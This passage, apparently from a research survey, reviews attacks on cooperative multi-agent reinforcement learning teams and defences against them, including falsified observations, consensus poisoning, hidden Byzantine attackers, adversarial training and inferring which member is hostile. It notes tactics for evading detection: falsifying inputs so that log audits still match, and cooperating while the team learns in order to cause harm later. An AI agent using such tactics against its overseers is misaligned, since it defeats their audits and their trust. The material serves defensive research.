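The Hadamard attack adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each member's input without reading the observations. The members' patterns are orthogonal to one another. For two members with two features each, they could be $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. The attacker needs to know only the number of members and the size and range of their inputs.

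The tests covered 22 tasks, including six StarCraft maps. On five of these maps, Misalign beat an attack based on an imitation of the team's policy at many budgets, and on 10m vs 11m it nearly matched an attack with full access to the policy. Recordings of 1,000 steps were often enough. On 10m vs 11m and two other maps, however, the Hadamard attack was hardly better than random noise.

These attacks compensate for the attacker's lack of knowledge by deceiving more members. Misalign remained effective when it attacked at least half the team (five Marines on 10m vs 11m). With fewer targets, the choice of target mattered. The prediction network can identify the members whose observations are easiest to predict from the others'. Attacking those members instead of random ones made the Hadamard attack more effective in most tests. Neither attack substitutes for seizing one member, and the comparison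 does not include a takeover.

An attack of this kind can also do harm without making the team fail. In a task where agents gather food from a grid, Misalign made games last up to 285% longer. If the team still finished the task, a count of food collected would not show most of that damage.

### What each attack requires

The attacks need different things before and after deployment:

| Attack | Before the attack | During the attack |
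|---|---|---|
| Takeover with a trained attacker | A simulator and the ability to run the team's policies in it | Control of one member's actions, and its observations |
| Lin and colleagues' false observations | The same, plus the parameters of the member's network | The ability to read and alter one member's input at every step |
| FGSM | The parameters of each attacked network | The ability to read and alter the inputs of the attacked members |
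| Imitation of the policy | Recordings of observations and actions | The same as FGSM |
| Misalign | Recordings of observations | The ability to read the whole team's inputs and alter those of many members |
| Hadamard | The number of members and the size and range of their inputs | The ability to alter the inputs of many members |

Researchers often present falsified observations as a more realistic threat than takeover, because the attacker doesn't need to control a machine. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument, although its own attack assumes that the attacker has white-box access and knows the global state. Lin and colleagues' attack also needs white-box access, because it computes gradients from the member's parameters. They suggest that an attacker could instead estimate the gradients through repeated queries or attack a replica of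 the network, but they did not test either method.

The more precise a false observation has to be, the harder it is to argue that the attack is realistic. A radio transmitter can shift a robot's satellite position reading from outside, but it can't easily read the true observation at every step and set a chosen pair of features to exact values before the policy acts. An attacker who can do that probably already has access to the robot's software, where changing the action would be just as easy. Only crude observation-only attacks, such as Hadamard, clearly require less access than a takeover, and they have to reach many team members.

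An attacker who could either take over a teammate or falsify its observations might prefer to falsify them, because this leaves less evidence. If an operator reruns a seized teammate's original policy on its logged observations, the policy's actions won't match the logged ones. If the attacker instead falsified the observations before the teammate logged them, the actions will match, and the teammate will appear to have worked correctly.

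## Teammates that keep learning or were trained against an attacker

Most of the teams described so far had fixed policies and had not trained against an attacker. If a team keeps learning, the attacker has to adapt to its changing policies but can also corrupt what the team learns. A team that trained against attackers may cope better when a teammate is taken over, though it may play too cautiously when there is no attacker.

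### Corrupting what the teammates learn

Some teams learn without a central trainer. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a network whose members each receive a private reward but want to maximise the average of all their rewards. Since they can't share the rewards, they share what they have learned from them. Member $i$ keeps parameters $\lambda^i$, which estimate the team's average reward, and $v^i$, which estimate the value of each state. At every step it adjusts both using its own reward, sends the adjusted versions $\tilde\lambda^i$ and $\tilde v^i$ to its neighbours, and then takes a weighted average of its own versions and theirs:

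$$\lambda^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda^j_t, \qquad v^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde v^j_t.$$

For each member, the weights $c_t(i,j)$ add up to 1. Averaging spreads information about every reward through the network, and each member uses the resulting estimates to improve its policy.

The attacker sends out its parameters like everyone else but skips the averaging, so the others move towards its values. Suppose two honest members start at 0, the attacker stays at 9, and the honest members give all three values equal weight. The honest members hold 3 after one round, 5 after two and about 6.3 after three.

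The two honest members' own rewards pull them back towards the value 0, but this effect weakens over time because the convergence proof requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, while the averaging weights stay above a fixed minimum. If the honest members kept relearning the value 0 at a constant rate of 0.1, they would settle at 7.5. With a shrinking rate, they end up at 9.

Figura and colleagues prove that all the members' estimates converge to values that fit only the attacker's reward, and that their policies converge to a local optimum for that reward. The attacker can choose the reward it learns from, so in principle it can choose what the team learns to do. The proof covers only a single attacker and estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features.

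They also ran a simulation with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five members moved around a 6 × 6 grid, and each lost reward for its distance from its own target cell and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their cells. With an attacker among them, only the attacker reached its cell.

The simulation supports a weaker claim than the theorem. The attacker's reward depended only on its own position and collisions, so the other agents had no reason to learn where their own cells were. The attack removed their training signal but did not teach them a specific harmful behaviour. Giving the attacker a reward for blocking a doorway, for example, would have tested whether it could.

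This attack works through messages during learning, so the attacker can behave normally in the environment. It doesn't threaten a team whose policies were fixed before the attacker arrived.

A common defence in consensus systems is to discard the most extreme values before averaging. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021), Figura and colleagues regard private rewards as the special difficulty in making this kind of learning team resilient. An honest member with an unusual reward may also send extreme values, and if its neighbours discard them, the team stops working towards that member's goals.

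### A hidden attacker that holds back

A team may also have to learn while an attacker is already overriding some of its actions. Ximing Sun and Yue Wang analyse this case in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, a theoretical paper from August 2026. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that keeps running but may do anything.

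In their model, a central learner plans an action for every member. A fixed group of members, the attackers, sees the plan and can replace its own part of it. The learner observes its planned actions, the rewards and the states, but never finds out who the attackers are or which actions the members actually took. It plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each.

Rewards alone are a poor measure of security here, because a team may do well only while the attackers are holding back. Sun and Wang therefore judge a policy $\pi$ by its guarantee $W(\pi)$, the return it would earn against the most damaging replacements. Let $v^*$ be the best guarantee any policy offers, $\pi_k$ the policy used in episode $k$, and $m_k$ its expected return given what the attackers actually do. Then

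$$\underbrace{\sum_k \left(v^* - W(\pi_k)\right)}_{\text{security regret}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \left(v^* - m_k\right)}_{\text{return regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \left(m_k - W(\pi_k)\right)}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

Suppose the best guarantee is 8. The team uses a policy that guarantees only 5 but earns 8 because the attackers do less harm than they could. The return regret for that episode is 0 and the security regret is 3.

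Sun and Wang prove that no learner can always avoid this gap. For example, a robot might have to choose between two corridors, one of which its compromised partner could block but never does. The robot earns full reward in both, so it never learns which one is safe. Whatever strategy it uses, there is a version of the game in which it picks the vulnerable corridor at least half the time on average, and its security regret grows in proportion to $K$.

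They also give a learning algorithm whose return regret grows roughly as $H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. Because this grows only with $\sqrt{K}$, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound on security regret is the same plus the expected response gap. If the attackers always respond in the most damaging way, the gap is zero and the team's policies become secure on average. An attacker that wants to cause harm later may therefore do better by cooperating while the team learns.

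The bound is far from practical, with a factor of 114 and a logarithmic term. For two members with two actions each, ten states and ten steps per episode, it exceeds $HK$, the largest regret possible, until the team has played more than 80 billion episodes. The algorithm also relies on an optimisation step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method. It uses a single central policy to plan for all members, so the result doesn't directly cover members that act on their own observations. The main text reports no experiments, so there is no finished team on which to test a new attacker.

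### Training the team against an attacker

Developers can also prepare a team before deployment through adversarial training, in which an attacker controls one member during training games. The attacker learns to lower the team's reward, while the other members learn to raise it despite the attack.

A team trained this way may learn to beat only the attacker it faced. If that attacker always ran away, the team has practised fighting one unit short, but not fighting alongside a member that stays and lures the others out of position. The most informative test is to freeze the trained team's policies and train a new attacker against them, because a new attacker may find weaknesses the first one missed.

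*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a team against a population of attackers. Its method, ROMANCE, selects attackers for how badly they disrupt the team and how much they differ from one another. The team and the attackers take turns training, so the population keeps changing as the team improves.

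On several SMAC maps, Yuan and colleagues found that ROMANCE's robustness was "comparable or better" than that of other methods. Their attackers can alter only a limited number of actions, so these results don't show that a ROMANCE team would survive a full takeover. Testing that would require a new attacker without the limit.

Training a team against varied attackers may not make it robust if each attacker strikes only one member at a time. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that teams trained against such attackers learn to respond, for instance by healing or guarding the member under attack, but remain vulnerable to a coordinated attack that strikes one member and then targets the helpers.

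*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* trains the team without any attackers. The team learns in ordinary cooperative games with an added penalty based on mutual information, which is meant to keep it performing well whichever members are compromised. This avoids the problems of choosing training attackers and overfitting to them, but it gives the team no practice with an attacker.

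### Inferring which member is the attacker

A team that trains against takeovers still has to decide how much to trust each member. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the members work this out during play. Several of these researchers also developed adversarial minority influence.

They give each member a hidden type, honest or attacker, which stays the same for the whole game. Earlier methods in effect train one policy to do well on average over all the possible types. Li and colleagues instead let each policy depend on a belief $p(\theta \mid h)$, the probability of each assignment of types $\theta$ given what the member has observed and done so far, $h$. The team's objective is

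$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid h)}\left[\min_{\pi^\alpha} V_\theta(s)\right],$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the types are $\theta$, and $\pi^\alpha$ is the attacker's policy.

One of their test games shows why inference helps. Two players choose actions for 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. Honest partners can settle on a fixed pattern and score every time, but an attacker can learn that pattern and make every round fail. Random choices protect against the attacker but waste half the rounds with an honest partner. If each success is worth one point and an attacker is present in half the games, the expected scores are:

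| How the honest member plays | Partner is honest | Partner is an attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed pattern | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Chooses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Knows the partner's type and plays accordingly | 100 | 50 | 75 |

No real player knows the type from the start, so a score of 75 is an upper limit. Li and colleagues prove that as a game goes on, the belief settles on the true types, and a policy that uses that belief does at least as well as one that doesn't. This result holds in the long run and depends on attackers behaving differently from honest members. If an attacker cooperates until the decisive moment, the team has little evidence of its type before then.

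Their algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, adds an attacker and a belief network to MAPPO. Each training game starts with a 50% chance of no attacker. Otherwise, the attacker's policy controls one member picked at random. The belief network has a memory and estimates the types from a member's own observations. It learns from the true types, which are available only during training.

The attacker trains more often than the team. In the two-player game, it learns after every batch of games, while the team and the belief network learn only after every tenth batch. In theory, the attacker should always be close to its best response to the current team, so that the team doesn't adapt to a weak opponent. Li and colleagues first tried giving the attacker a higher learning rate, but this could make training unstable.

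### How the inferring team did against fresh attackers

Li and colleagues froze every part of the finished team, including the belief network, and used PPO to train a new attacker to minimise the reward. They trained each team with five random seeds and attacked every member in turn, which made 20 attacks for a team of four. Attacking every member also avoids the problem of earlier takeover studies, which attacked only one.

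Besides the two-player game, they used a foraging task, in which four agents collect food on a 12 × 12 grid, and the SMAC map 4m vs 3m. The foraging agents could not collide, so the attacker could not simply block the others. On 4m vs 3m, a takeover leaves three honest Marines against three enemies, a fight that a well-trained team can win. Losing one member's contribution therefore has little effect, and the test mainly measures whether the other three can fight well with an attacker among them.

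EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible reward against the fresh attackers in all three games. It also did as well as an ideal version that was told the true types, so having to infer them barely reduced its reward in these games.

The SMAC replays show how the other teams failed. Against a MADDPG team, the attacker moved down the map and drew two teammates away, leaving the third to face all three enemies. Unlike the EIR-MAPPO teams, the MAPPO Marines did not concentrate their fire or kite (step out of an enemy's range so that it has to chase instead of shooting).

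The comparison with MAPPO doesn't show that inferring types caused the improvement. The MAPPO team always trained with four Marines against three, so it may never have needed careful tactics. EIR-MAPPO had an attacker on its team in half of its training games, so it practiced fighting with only three cooperating Marines.

EAR-MAPPO is a fairer comparison because it also trains with attackers but has no belief network. Its Marines sometimes kited, but split their fire between two enemies. In one replay, the attacker advanced and two teammates at half health retreated, apparently taking it for an ally coming to help. Their retreat exposed a badly wounded Marine, which died immediately. A team that recognised the attacker would have had less reason to retreat.

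Li and colleagues also tested three other disturbances: a member acting at random, a member with falsified observations, and attackers trained against a team that used a different algorithm. Averaged over a broad range of disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's reward was higher than the other methods' by 5.81% in the two-player game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% on SMAC. The paper doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best competing method or with the average of the competing methods.

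EIR-MAPPO resisted falsified observations without training against them, while RMAAC, a method designed for falsified observations, failed when an attacker controlled a member's actions. This fits the argument that taking over a member is at least as strong an attack as falsifying observations. But these results come from small teams, and Li, Mao and colleagues found in a much larger study that robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably carry over to the other.

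Li and colleagues never tested more than one attacker at a time, or an attacker that interferes only occasionally, though they regard both as straightforward extensions. Either would make inference harder, because two attackers could support each other's behaviour and an occasional attacker would look honest most of the time.

### Working with strangers

Every method so far assumes that the team trained together. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with agents it has never encountered, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Rescue robots from different organisations might have to do this after an earthquake. Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that every agent is working towards the team's success.

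Shafipour and Fallah (2021), in *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary*, drop that assumption. Their agents spread out to complete separate tasks, such as clearing mines or fighting fires, and each chooses its own task without communicating. One agent may be trying to stop the others. Their algorithm, OEATA-A, runs on a single agent, which estimates how each of the others makes its choices and uses these estimates to predict what they will do next and to identify enemies among them.

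Predicting what a teammate will do goes further than deciding whether it is honest. An agent that can predict which task a stranger will choose can pick a different one, and it can plan around an enemy's actions in the same way.

*Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) is a position paper without experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues knew of no other work on the problem at the time. They point out that an agent may need to treat an attacker differently from a partner with little skill. Such a partner may become useful if others help it or leave it the easier tasks, but an attacker could exploit the same help.

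An attacker and an unskilled partner can be hard to tell apart by results alone. In the StarCraft experiment of Lin and colleagues, a Stalker that acted at random did most of the damage that a trained attacker did. Their behaviour over time is more informative, since an attacker should do the most harm when the stakes are high, while an unskilled partner will also fail when the stakes are low.

Fujimoto and colleagues also stress that new agents may join a team while it is working. Training such a team requires assumptions about how often attackers join and how varied they are, and a reward that accounts for their number and type. Designers of a takeover defence can avoid some of these questions by assuming a single attacker that stays the same for the whole game.

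### What suspicion costs an honest team

Preparing for an attacker can lower the team's reward when nobody attacks. Suppose a bold policy earns 20 with an honest team and 9 under attack, while a cautious one earns 17 and 15. The cautious policy is better on average only if attacks occur in more than a third of games. A team that meets attackers in half its training games would learn the cautious policy, even if attacks are rare after deployment. Inferring types reduces this loss, because a team can start boldly and become cautious once it has evidence of an attacker.

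In the tests by Li and colleagues, EIR-MAPPO did about as well as ordinary MAPPO when no agent was compromised. The researchers partly selected for this result, since during training they saved a new version of the team only if it had become more robust without losing cooperative reward.

M3DDPG, an older method, trains each agent to expect small worst-case changes in everyone else's actions. When Li and colleagues made these changes large, the team could not learn the cooperative task at all, so the researchers used the largest changes that still allowed full cooperation. For the same reason, they had to reduce the training disturbance for RMAAC, another older method, from 0.5 to 0.05 in the two-player game.

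A team that infers types can also mistake an honest member for an attacker. In StarCraft, a wounded Marine that steps back is kiting properly, while a healthy one that steps back may be abandoning the fight. A member that can't see its teammate's situation clearly may confuse the two.

The share of attackers in training affects how often the network mistakes an honest teammate for an attacker. EIR-MAPPO's belief network trains on games in which each member of a four-member team has a 12.5% chance of being the attacker. If a teammate does something that is 100 times more likely from an attacker than from an honest member, a network calibrated to those games would put the probability that it is an attacker at 93%. But if only one member in a thousand is really an attacker, the correct figure is 9%, and most members that behave this way would be honest. Li and colleagues do not report how often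 the network makes this mistake, although the good cooperative rewards suggest it did little harm in their games.

*Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) describes one such error. In federated learning, agents train separately and combine their parameters, and an attacker can push the combined policy in the wrong direction. The study's defence greatly reduced the attacker's effect, but early in training it marked an honest agent as a probable attacker and only later corrected the mistake. A long training run leaves time for that correction, but a team in a SMAC battle may lose before it trusts the member again.
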